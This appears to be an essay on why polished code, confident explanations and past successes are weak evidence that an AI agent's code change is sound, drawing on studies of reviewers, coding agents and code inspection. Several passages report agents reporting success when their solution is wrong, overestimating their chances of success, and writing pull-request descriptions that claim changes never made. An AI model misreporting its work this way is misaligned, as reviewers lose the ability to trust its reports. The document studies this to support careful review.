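*An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to code review than choosing code to reuse. Thirty-seven students, most of them graduates, reviewed six patches (small changes that fix a fault) to a large open-source program for drawing charts. They worked in an ordinary programming environment with an eye tracker, had up to ten minutes for each patch, and could read the whole program. Each bug report gave the patch a high or low priority and described the patch's author as either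 a senior developer on $100 an hour or a developer on $40 an hour. The researchers varied these labels independently of the code, which avoids the main weakness of the experiment with 18 Java classes.

The author's supposed seniority made no detectable difference to the outcome. Students accepted 54% of the patches labelled as a senior developer's work and 57% of the others, and spent 429 and 420 seconds on them, respectively. However, they gave more of their attention to the relevant part of the code when the author was supposedly senior.

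The students spent longer on patches labeled high-priority (449 seconds) than on those labeled low-priority (406 seconds). They also looked more at the tests for the high-priority patches and rated those patches as better overall. They accepted 56% of the high-priority patches and 50% of the low-priority ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The label did not shorten the time available, so the students probably took it as a sign that the patch mattered, without feeling under pressure. A real deadline could make them hurry instead. The difference in time is also weak evidence. Of the researchers' twelve performance comparisons, only total time and total time spent looking differed significantly, by a small margin, and these two measure much the same thing.

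In a questionnaire afterwards, 68% of the students said that urgency did not affect their decision to accept or reject a patch, and about 60% said the same of the author's expertise. Yabesi and colleagues conclude that the students failed to notice an influence on how they reviewed. The eye tracking and quality ratings support this, but the questions were about the decision. The labels did not measurably change that, so most of the students may have been right. Relying on reviewers' own accounts of what they look at would still be unwise, since the labels changed where the students looked and hardly any of the students mentioned the author when listing what mattered to them.

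Reputation may have mattered so much less here than in the experiments on reuse because the students were reviewing code, not choosing it. Someone looking for a payment library can easily reject a doubtful one and try the next, so it makes sense to spend time only on the candidates that look good. A reviewer has to respond to each change, whoever wrote it, and a senior author's name could lead them to skim the code or to study it because it is probably worth understanding. Yabesi and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction, but their 37 students had little professional experience and may defer to seniority differently from employees who know the senior developer and will have to work with them afterwards.

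The reuse experiments with the Java classes could not test whether spending more time on code helps people catch mistakes, because all the classes worked. Yabesi and colleagues did measure accuracy, and the students judged patches correctly about two thirds of the time. They were right for 70% of high-priority patches and 63% of low-priority ones, and for 68% of patches by senior authors and 65% of those by junior authors. Neither difference was statistically significant.

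## Why polished code and confident explanations say less when a model wrote them

A programmer normally has to understand a change to describe it clearly. A good description, a helpful comment or a tidy function therefore gives reviewers some evidence that the programmer understood the change, although none of these affects how well the code works. A language model, the part of a coding agent that generates its text and code, can produce all three in seconds whether or not the code is right.

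### Costly signals

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained why employers might value a degree even if the course taught nothing useful. Employers can't observe ability directly, but they can see the degree. If less able people find a degree much harder to get, most of them will decide it isn't worth the effort, so the people who have one will be more able on average. If a degree were equally hard for everyone to get, it would not help employers tell applicants apart, even if it were expensive.

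The same condition applies to code. Good documentation is evidence that a change is sound only if careless authors find it harder to produce than careful ones do. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in the light of new evidence, shows how much this matters. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 80% of changes are sound, and that human authors document 90% of their sound changes well but only 30% of their unsound ones, because people who haven't thought a change through struggle to explain it. The probability that a well-documented change is sound is then

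(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.78, or about 92%.

Now suppose that a model's changes are sound just as often, but that it documents 98% of the sound ones and 95% of the unsound ones well. The probability becomes

(0.98 × 0.8) / (0.98 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.784 / 0.974, or about 80%.

Good documentation from the model is very weak evidence that a change is sound. The human authors were three times as likely to document a sound change well as an unsound one, while the model was only 1.03 times as likely. The model's code is no worse than the human code in this example, but a reviewer who trusts its documentation as much as a human's will be 92% sure that a well-documented change is sound when they should be 80% sure.

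Poor documentation would still lower the probability that a change is sound, to 36% for a human author and 62% for the model, but only 26 of every 1,000 changes from the model would be poorly documented. If half the changes came from people and half from the model, and reviewers couldn't tell which were which, a well-documented change would be sound about 86% of the time. Careful people would then get less credit for their documentation.

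### Job applications and scientific papers

The best evidence that a written cue can lose its value comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. The researchers had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it addressed the particular job.

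Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, proposals worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Applicants who spent longer on a proposal scored higher, and those who scored higher were more likely, once hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers valued a proposal that was one standard deviation better about as much as a $26 discount, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. In April 2023 the website added a button that writes the proposal. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points in the later data, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT.

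By 2024 the score no longer predicted a five-star rating, and employers valued a better proposal at only about $15. The time an applicant spent on the application still predicted a good result almost as well as before, so care still mattered, but employers could no longer see it in the writing. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carried no information, and employers there hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The comparison over time can't rule out other changes in the market, and the later ratings cover only 1,659 jobs.

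Employers noticed the change quickly. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website in the months around the button's launch and found that the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the button, since employers couldn't tell which letters had used it, and it fell further among experienced employers. The correlation between replies and applicants' reputation scores rose by 22%. Code reviewers may adjust more slowly, because an employer on Freelancer.com soon sees whether the job got done, while a double charge may not be discovered for months.

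In science, complex writing is one cue that has reversed. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million papers that researchers had posted online before peer review. Papers with longer sentences and words were more likely to be published later if they showed no sign of AI assistance, but less likely if they did. Perhaps researchers with weaker results relied more on the model's prose. The test for AI assistance was imperfect, though, and complex prose is a different kind of polish from tidy code.

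In a podcast about his paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can make written cues either weaker or stronger evidence of skill, depending on whom it helps. In the example above, documentation would become better evidence if AI improved it mostly for sound changes. *Labor market signals* (2026) found the opposite for cover letters, where language models helped weaker applicants most. When an agent writes both the code and the documentation, there may be no difference left to detect between careful and careless authors.

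### Long explanations and confident ones

Models also explain their work, and people find the explanations persuasive. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people language models' answers to general-knowledge and exam questions and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have rated the right answer higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing the answer with the higher internal model probability, which the explanations did not show, would have been correct 75% to 78% of the time.

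The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones, typically 64 to 115 words, made people more confident than short ones, which in turn made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People seem to have treated length as a sign of knowledge, which is reasonable with a human expert, who would run out of things to say about an unfamiliar subject.

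People gave lower estimates when the explanation began with "I am not sure", and when the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were more accurate. So a model's expressed confidence can be a useful cue, as an eyewitness's can, but only if it is tied to the chance of being right. These participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers, and the models are now old. A reviewer who is able to read the code and actually reads it is in a better position.

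Later coding agents were also overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared agents' estimates of their chances of success with how often they succeeded. In one example, the estimate was 72% before the agent had written any code and 78% partway through. The three agents tested, which newer models have since replaced, all overestimated their chances and succeeded between 22% and 35% of the time.

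*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests a reason. In its experiment, an agent working with business software almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong. Mistakes in the code produced error messages, but breaking a business rule usually did not. Similarly, if the retry in the payment fix had crashed, the agent would have received an error to correct, but a retry that charges the customer twice runs without any error.

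### Redundant code and friendly comments

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) looked for new functions that duplicate existing ones, a defect that tidy code can easily hide. Programmers try to reuse a project's existing functions because, if two functions do the same job, somebody may later fix a fault in one and forget the other. The researchers compared agents' pull requests with people's in crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a model to represent each function as a list of numbers, with similar lists for functions that have similar purposes, even if the code is worded differently. They scored each pull request by the closest match between any new function and any existing one.

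The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, on a scale where 1 means the closest match. Simpler measures, such as the number of lines added and the complexity of the code, hardly differed between agents and people across a larger set of Python projects. A reviewer reading only the diff would probably not notice the redundancy, because the existing function is elsewhere in the project. If the online shop already had a function that resends requests with an idempotency key, an agent could write a second retry function without the key, and the diff would still be easy to read.

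Huang and colleagues used software to classify the emotions in human reviewers' comments. Comments on AI agents' pull requests were more often neutral or joyful than comments on people's, and less often angry or disgusted, but they were also more often sad. The researchers conclude that plausible-looking code may make reviewers less vigilant.

This is possible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The redundancy scores come from 617 pull requests in one project, and the emotion data from 3,858 across many projects. The researchers did not check whether reviewers were friendlier about the redundant ones. Tone is also a poor measure of scrutiny, since reviewers may see no point in getting angry with a program, and one who spots a duplicate function can politely ask for its removal. The software that classified emotions was trained on general English, so it may have misread technical remarks.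 The results do show that agents' greater redundancy did not come with more hostile comments.

### One misreading in the code, the tests and the description

Suppose the agent that wrote the payment fix wrongly assumed that a timeout means the payment didn't go through. That would explain the missing key and the tests that miss the double charge. It would also lead the agent to describe the change as a safe retry for failed payments. The reviewer would see code, tests and a description that agree, but because all three depend on the same assumption, they aren't independent evidence that the change is safe.

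Mistaken assumptions cause many of the faults in agents' work. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 400 attempts by four models to solve programming tasks, including the models' written reasoning. They traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches to a false claim in that reasoning. In one case, a model claimed that existing code handled every numbered e-mail field, when it handled only the first two. When the researchers corrected such a claim just before the agent submitted its work, the agent fixed the related defect 89% of the time. Nearly all the successful attempts also contained false claims, which usually did no harm, so finding one does not show that the patch is wrong.

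*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how faulty code affects the tests that a model writes for it. The researchers had five models solve short Python problems and kept solutions that were wrong but not obviously wrong. When a model wrote tests from the task description alone, the tests caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when it wrote them later in the conversation that had produced the faulty code. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not remove the disadvantage.

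At these rates, passing tests adds little evidence that a change is sound. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 80% of changes are sound, and that every sound change passes its tests. Passing tests that catch 14% of faults raises the probability that a change is sound only to 82%, and passing tests that catch 25% raises it to 84%. Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults for being hard to find, so tests in ordinary work may catch a larger share.

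A reviewer might instead count the tests, or look at coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Neither helped much here, since the tests usually ran more than 95% of the lines and the methods that produced the most tests did not find the most faults. A test can run a faulty line and pass because it expects the wrong result. In an example from *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a test written from faulty code required "false", while a test written from the corrected code required "true". Fixing the fault would make the first test fail. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models wrote more tests confirming a fault, and fewer exposing it, when they worked from the faulty version.

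Much stronger agents have the same weakness on larger tasks. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents, including ones that use Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build features in real projects over several stages, and checked each stage with hidden tests. The new behaviour passed these tests in 50.4% of all stages and in 52.7% of stages where the agent's own final tests had passed, so those passes were almost no evidence that the new behaviour worked. For Claude Opus 5.5, the hidden-test pass rate was 68.6% when the agent's own tests passed and 68.1% when they failed.

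Errors left over from earlier stages lowered these figures, but they don't explain why the agents' own tests were so uninformative. Among stages that followed a successful one, about 70% passed the hidden tests, compared with about 71% when the agent's own tests had passed. The researchers also looked at 239 stages that failed the hidden tests even though the agent's tests passed and covered every stated requirement, and there was no failed stage immediately before them. Just over half of these failures were caused by faulty logic or a misread specification.

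A model's tests can be independent and still miss most faults. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, even tests written from the description missed three quarters of the faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults in model-written code, even with an explicit description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the fault.

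Asking another agent for its opinion may not help much either. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that agents judging finished code without knowing its author were right only 53% of the time. AI reviewers do better with outside evidence. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that structured but unchecked evidence made AI reviewers catch more defects but also reject more sound patches. When given official test results instead, five of the six reviewers improved on both counts.

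A pull request's description is a better guide to what the agent changed than to whether the change is right. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally matched their diffs. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a clear mismatch in only 1.7% of 23,247 agent pull requests. Projects accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Unfinished work probably explains some of that difference, since common problems included placeholder text and claims about changes the agent had not made. But a description can match the diff and still repeat its mistake, as when "Resends the payment request after a timeout" accurately describes code that charges the customer twice.

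### What polish is still good for

Tidy code still helps reviewers when a model wrote it. Polish has been useful to them both as evidence of the author's care and because it makes code easier to check, and only the first use depends on polish being hard to produce. A clear function is equally easy to follow whether a model or a person wrote it, and programmers inspecting code with poor names and indentation have missed more defects. If models make tidy code easier to produce, reviewers who read it can find more defects in the same time.

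Clear explanations can also expose a mistake. Suppose the agent writes in a comment, "A timeout means the payment company has not charged the card, so it is safe to retry." This is false, but it states the assumption the whole change depends on, and a reviewer who knows that a charge can succeed even if the reply is lost can reject it in seconds. Without the comment, the reviewer would have to infer the assumption from the code. A vaguer comment such as "handles timeouts robustly" sounds just as confident but gives the reviewer no specific claim to check.

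## Why experience with people or other models predicts a new model poorly

Someone who has seen a colleague solve a hard problem expects her to manage easier ones of the same kind. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) explains this by people's assumption that the chance of success rises with a person's ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. If so, success on a hard task is strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. Standardised tests rely on similar assumptions.

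This reasoning works when the author of a change finds the same things hard as other people do, but a language model may not. People apply it to models anyway. *Position* (2024), a critique of claims about artificial general intelligence, quotes psychologists who explain that knowledge of humans is the most accessible basis for guessing what an unknown agent is like.

### What people expect after seeing one answer

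Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise about models. In an online survey, each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. The respondent then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

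For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change people's expectations about the second. The exceptions were predictable enough that a small language model trained on the responses could distinguish pairs that changed people's minds from pairs that didn't 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But people's expectations could be wrong. Those who saw Llama-2 (70B) work out which positions some soccer players held after a series of swaps became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it failed to solve.

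The researchers then asked how well these expectations would guide people in deciding when to use each of eight models. They scored each question as

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's estimate of the chance that it will, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. Each value of α corresponds to a person who uses the model only when they are at least α/(1 + α) confident in it. That is 50% when α is 1, and 99% when α is 99, which suits work where mistakes are very costly. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the best average score at the 50% threshold (0.569, on a scale from 0 to 1) but the worst at 99% (0.379). Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest at 99%, with 0.392.

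Vafa and colleagues conclude that capable models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high. But the best and worst models differed by only 0.013 at 99%, and the researchers predicted people's expectations from the survey instead of watching anyone use the models. All eight models are also old.

An example from the paper shows why the problem could still arise with newer models. Suppose one model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. A second, better model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user may correctly use the first model only for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If the user then gives the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong, while the first model makes no mistakes.

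### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for models

Researchers often call this unevenness the "jagged frontier", after a 2023 experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4. According to Dreyfuss and Raux's summary, the consultants were less productive overall when they misjudged whether a task was beyond the model.

Dreyfuss and Raux ran experiments with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them, and people solved 67%. ChatGPT was no more likely to solve the problems people found easy than the ones they found hard. Participants who predicted its results still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, though difficulty affected their predictions roughly half as much as it affected other participants' predictions about a person. Those who predicted ChatGPT's results also lost more confidence in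 it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

The researchers found a similar reaction to a chatbot that answers parenting questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. Some parents saw understandable mistakes, like answering a question about which brand of car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others saw odd ones, more like answering that question with advice about baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds of mistake as equally useless, but 49% of those who saw understandable mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw odd ones. Parents rated most of the chatbot's answers as very useful, so its odd mistakes were a poor guide to its overall quality.

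A later experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect on use. The researchers showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use it, and could win 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents and the others bid 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that both patterns were easy to notice, and that people may accept a tool with unusual weaknesses if they can tell what those weaknesses are.

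A reviewer usually can't see an agent's weaknesses so clearly. If the agent that fixed the payment timeouts had also written a difficult scheduling algorithm correctly, the reviewer might reasonably expect it to handle a short retry function. Success with the algorithm would justify that expectation for a human programmer, but it is much weaker evidence about the agent.

### Different models, versions and runs

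Experience with one model is also a poor guide to another, even when both are among the best available. The firm Artificial Analysis tests how often models guess when they don't know a fact, and publishes the result as a "hallucination rate". Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. A rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

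The rates below come from that page and from two Artificial Analysis announcements, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
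| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

One model can know more than another but be wrong more often when it gives an answer. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and about 2% wrongly, so about 96% of its definite answers were right. The scores that Artificial Analysis published for Claude Opus 5.5 imply that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly, so about 79% of its definite answers were right. Someone who had learned from Argon that a definite answer is almost always correct would trust Opus too much.

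The test covers factual recall, so these figures don't measure how often the models write faulty code. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that in coding, attempts that might not work can be useful. The comparison between companies is also imperfect because the models ran at different effort settings. For Gemini 4 Carbon, changing the setting from medium to high nearly tripled the rate.

A new version of a model can be better than the last in some ways and worse in others. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but its hallucination rate was nine percentage points higher. By contrast, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that an earlier Google update lowered the hallucination rate by 38 points. GPT-6.2 Sol improved on the overall index but scored three points lower than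 GPT-6.1 Sol as a coding agent. The main reason, according to Artificial Analysis, was that it more often omitted key facts in one of the component tests.

Even the same version can give different results on different runs, because language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same prompt five times and estimated a probability from the mix of answers. One good result is therefore only limited evidence about the next. An agent that handled the payment fix correctly on 80% of its runs would still succeed three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

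People don't separate these records as carefully as they should. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers had fixed the system's accuracy separately for each task. When participants' estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over is sensible with a real system, whose abilities may be related, but here it had no basis. The paper also describes earlier research in which a poor result from one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones.

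### Ability, benevolence and integrity in a model

Ability is the easiest to establish for a model of the three qualities people look for in each other. Users can test the model on tasks like the ones they plan to give it, with the same version and settings, and record the results for each kind of work. Published test results are less useful for judging a single change. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56% on FrontierCode, which tests whether an agent's changes are good enough for a real project to accept. That average is a reason for a reviewer to read the agent's work, but it doesn't show whether this payment fix is good enough to accept.

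Benevolence is harder to establish. A colleague may care about the team that has to maintain her code, and her past behaviour is evidence of that. People disagree about whether a model can care about anyone, and a reviewer can't tell from its code. Lee and See proposed the nearest substitute, which is the purpose the designers built the system for. Users can learn about that purpose from what the developer publishes and from how the model behaves in tests, but the developer has a reason to describe the model favourably because it wants to sell it.

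People may assume that a model will choose what they would choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose when acting on behalf of a person. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. A developer who asks an agent to reduce failed payments may likewise assume that it will avoid charging anyone twice, even though the request doesn't say so.

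Users can observe more of an agent's integrity, such as whether it follows a project's rules, reports failed tests and admits what it doesn't know. The hallucination rate measures something close to the last of these, but only for factual questions. As with ability, this evidence applies only to the tested model. But *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that when one AI system acted immorally, people judged all AI systems more harshly. One human assistant's immoral act affected people's view of other human assistants, but not of humans in general.

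### When nobody can hold the author to account

A reviewer can ask a human author what happens if the payment company charges the card but its reply gets lost, and the author may remember considering this or realise that she didn't. An agent will also answer, but its answer is newly generated text and may not describe how it arrived at the code. The reviewer therefore has to check the answer against the code, and can't learn much from how readily the agent gave it.

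People are more careful even before a review begins when they could be embarrassed or punished for a mistake, but an agent has no job or standing in the team to lose. Its developer has a reputation to protect and may improve the next version if enough customers complain, but that won't make the agent more careful with today's change. A team can add a rule about idempotency keys to its agent's instructions. This may prevent the same mistake from recurring, whereas an embarrassed colleague might become more careful about payments in general.

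The person who submits the code can supply some of what is missing. She can explain the purpose of the change and the conditions it has to meet. She can also write a test in which the payment company charges the card and then drops the connection, put her name to the change, and agree to repair it if it fails. Reviewers therefore have reason to care who she is, and some say they consider the prompter's expertise.

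A contributor's accountability protects the project only if she has read the code and can judge it. If she just passes the reviewer's questions to the agent and pastes back its replies, the reviewer learns little more than by asking the agent directly. Her track record can then mislead the reviewer, because she earned it with code she wrote and understood.

### Abandoning algorithms and preferring them

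People can also trust a program too little. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) described "algorithm aversion", in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes and judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. According to Biswas and colleagues, this can happen even when the algorithm performs better than the alternative. Logg and colleagues (2019) described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

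Both can be true if people start out with a good opinion of an algorithm and lose it when they see a mistake. Another explanation, from Dreyfuss and Raux, is that people's reactions depend on which results they happen to see. People become too pessimistic after seeing an algorithm make a silly mistake and too optimistic after seeing it succeed at something difficult.

Recent experiments suggest that people can also react too weakly to errors. In the diagram experiment, people who had seen the tool fail once, three times or five times in ten attempts bid an average of 27, 24 and 21 cents for a chance to win 50. To maximise their average winnings, they should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents if they expected the same success rates to continue. They therefore greatly undervalued the tool when it was most reliable, but bid close to the right price when it was least reliable. They may also have bid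 cautiously because they had to write their own instructions for the tool. Biswas and colleagues similarly found that participants changed their estimates of the system's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires.

Neither experiment compared the AI system with a human adviser, so they don't show that algorithm aversion has disappeared. Anthis and colleagues also point out that much of the older research used simple tools, such as those that recommend one of two options, and may not apply to systems that produce whole documents or programs.

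### Whether users can learn where a model fails

Feedback helps if it is quick and clear. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI system, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Easy and hard problems appeared on the screen in different colours. The AI system solved 66% of both types, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use AI only for the hard ones.

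For some participants, the system had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. Afterwards, 55% of them chose the best policy and 34% chose to use AI for everything. Among participants who saw the same system presented as an anonymous "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% chose AI for everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But making the system seem human apparently encouraged people to judge it as they would judge a person, even after 60 results.

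Ordinary use seldom provides such clear feedback. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations it classed as failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Most conversations contained only one message from the user, who may have noticed the problem and left. Even in longer conversations, users gave no sign of about half the failures. Faults in code, such as the double charge, can stay hidden for much longer.

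More experience without clear feedback can reinforce a mistaken belief. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants accurately predicted how long simple tasks would take them on their own, but overestimated how much time AI would save. Those who had done a task with AI were more likely to hold this belief. The experiment was about speed, but someone who never compares an agent's work with an alternative could misjudge its accuracy in the same way.

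Another option is to teach people a model's weaknesses directly. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) re-examined an earlier attempt, which had not made people more accurate at answering questions with a language model's help. In the paper's own user study, teaching did help people predict when a model was likely to fail. The two results are compatible, because someone may know not to trust a model's answer and still be unable to find the right one. Likewise, a warning that an agent writes payment code badly is most useful to a reviewer who understands payments.

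The lessons also differ between models. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill they required and looked for skills on which a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a newer model, had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who learned to avoid problems requiring that skill would still encounter almost nine tenths of GPT-4o's errors.

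## How thorough human code review was before AI wrote much of the code

A reviewer who can't predict where a model will fail has to find its mistakes by reading the code. Reviewers have always missed mistakes, even in the work of colleagues they knew well. So whether people now review AI-written code superficially depends partly on how closely they read code before AI wrote much of it.

### Formal inspection

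The most demanding kind of review dates from the 1970s. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the method Fagan and his colleagues used at IBM. A team of about four people met to inspect a program's design and later its code. The team consisted of the designer, the coder, a tester and a trained moderator, who preferably came from another project.

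Before the meeting, each member studied the material alone, using lists of the errors that recent inspections had found most often. At the meeting a "reader", usually the coder, went through the program aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. The team recorded errors but did not discuss how to fix them. Afterwards the author fixed the errors and the moderator checked that all of them had been dealt with. If the fixes changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again. Under these rules, the reader would have had to go through the branch of the payment fix that runs after a timeout, with a tester present.

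Fagan's inspections took a lot of time. For systems programming, such as an operating system, he suggested planning for 125 lines of code an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. At those rates, a thousand lines would take each of four people about 15 hours, not counting the time to fix errors. He limited sessions to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that, and warned that teams tended to put inspections aside under pressure of work.

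### Where the detection rates and speed limits come from

The highest detection rate in Fagan's paper, 82%, comes from a single program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote at the insurance company Aetna in 1975. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements, later testing found another 8, and nobody found any more in six months of use. The 82% is therefore the combined result of two inspections rather than one reading of the code, and it leaves out any errors that remained undiscovered. Fagan's source was an IBM marketing newsletter, so the figure comes from a vendor. In one systems project, the two inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

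Fagan later had a commercial interest in inspection. When he wrote *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), he was president of Michael Fagan Associates and was working to improve the "Fagan Defect-Free Process".

Another common rule is that nobody should review more than 200 lines an hour. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) described this as best practice, citing Kemerer and Paulk's research on programs submitted by students. It is a reasonable guide, but not a universal limit. The Aetna team inspected code at 539 statements an hour and still produced Fagan's best result. Fagan presented his own slower rates as a starting point for scheduling, which teams could replace once they had data from their own projects.

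### The lightweight review that replaced inspection

Companies found it hard to keep up inspections. Rigby and colleagues mention that meetings were difficult to schedule and that tight deadlines made reviews easy to ignore (*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, 2014). By 2018, lightweight review with online tools was the norm in many companies and open-source projects, according to a study of Google by Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (*Modern Code Review*).

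Researchers call this practice modern code review. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, credit the term to Jason Cohen, whose 2006 book on the subject came from SmartBear Software, a software tool vendor. They note that the practice has no strict guidelines. Reviewers read a change when it suits them, and nobody has to prepare, use a checklist, read at a set speed or follow every branch of the code unless the project requires it.

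Dropping the meeting may not have done much harm. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) cites several studies in which meetings did not help people find more defects, and only one in which they did. Dropping the other requirements may matter more, because a reviewer can now approve a change without reading all of it.

Some projects did not even require that much. Beller and colleagues examined more than 30 established open-source projects that claimed to review code and found only two that consistently reviewed every change. LibreOffice, for example, mostly reviewed code by new developers. At Tycho, part of the Eclipse project, developers only had to offer a change for review and wait three days before merging it. McIntosh and colleagues also had trouble finding projects to study, because they could link only 14% of the changes in one LibreOffice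 release, and 2% of those in an Android release, to a recorded review. Developers may have reviewed some of the other changes without leaving a linkable record.

### What reviewers found

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. Of 873 programmers who answered a survey, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. The researchers then classified 570 review comments. Only 14% were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as making code clearer or removing unused parts. Of the 78 comments about defects, most concerned simple logic errors, and only six raised a high-level problem.

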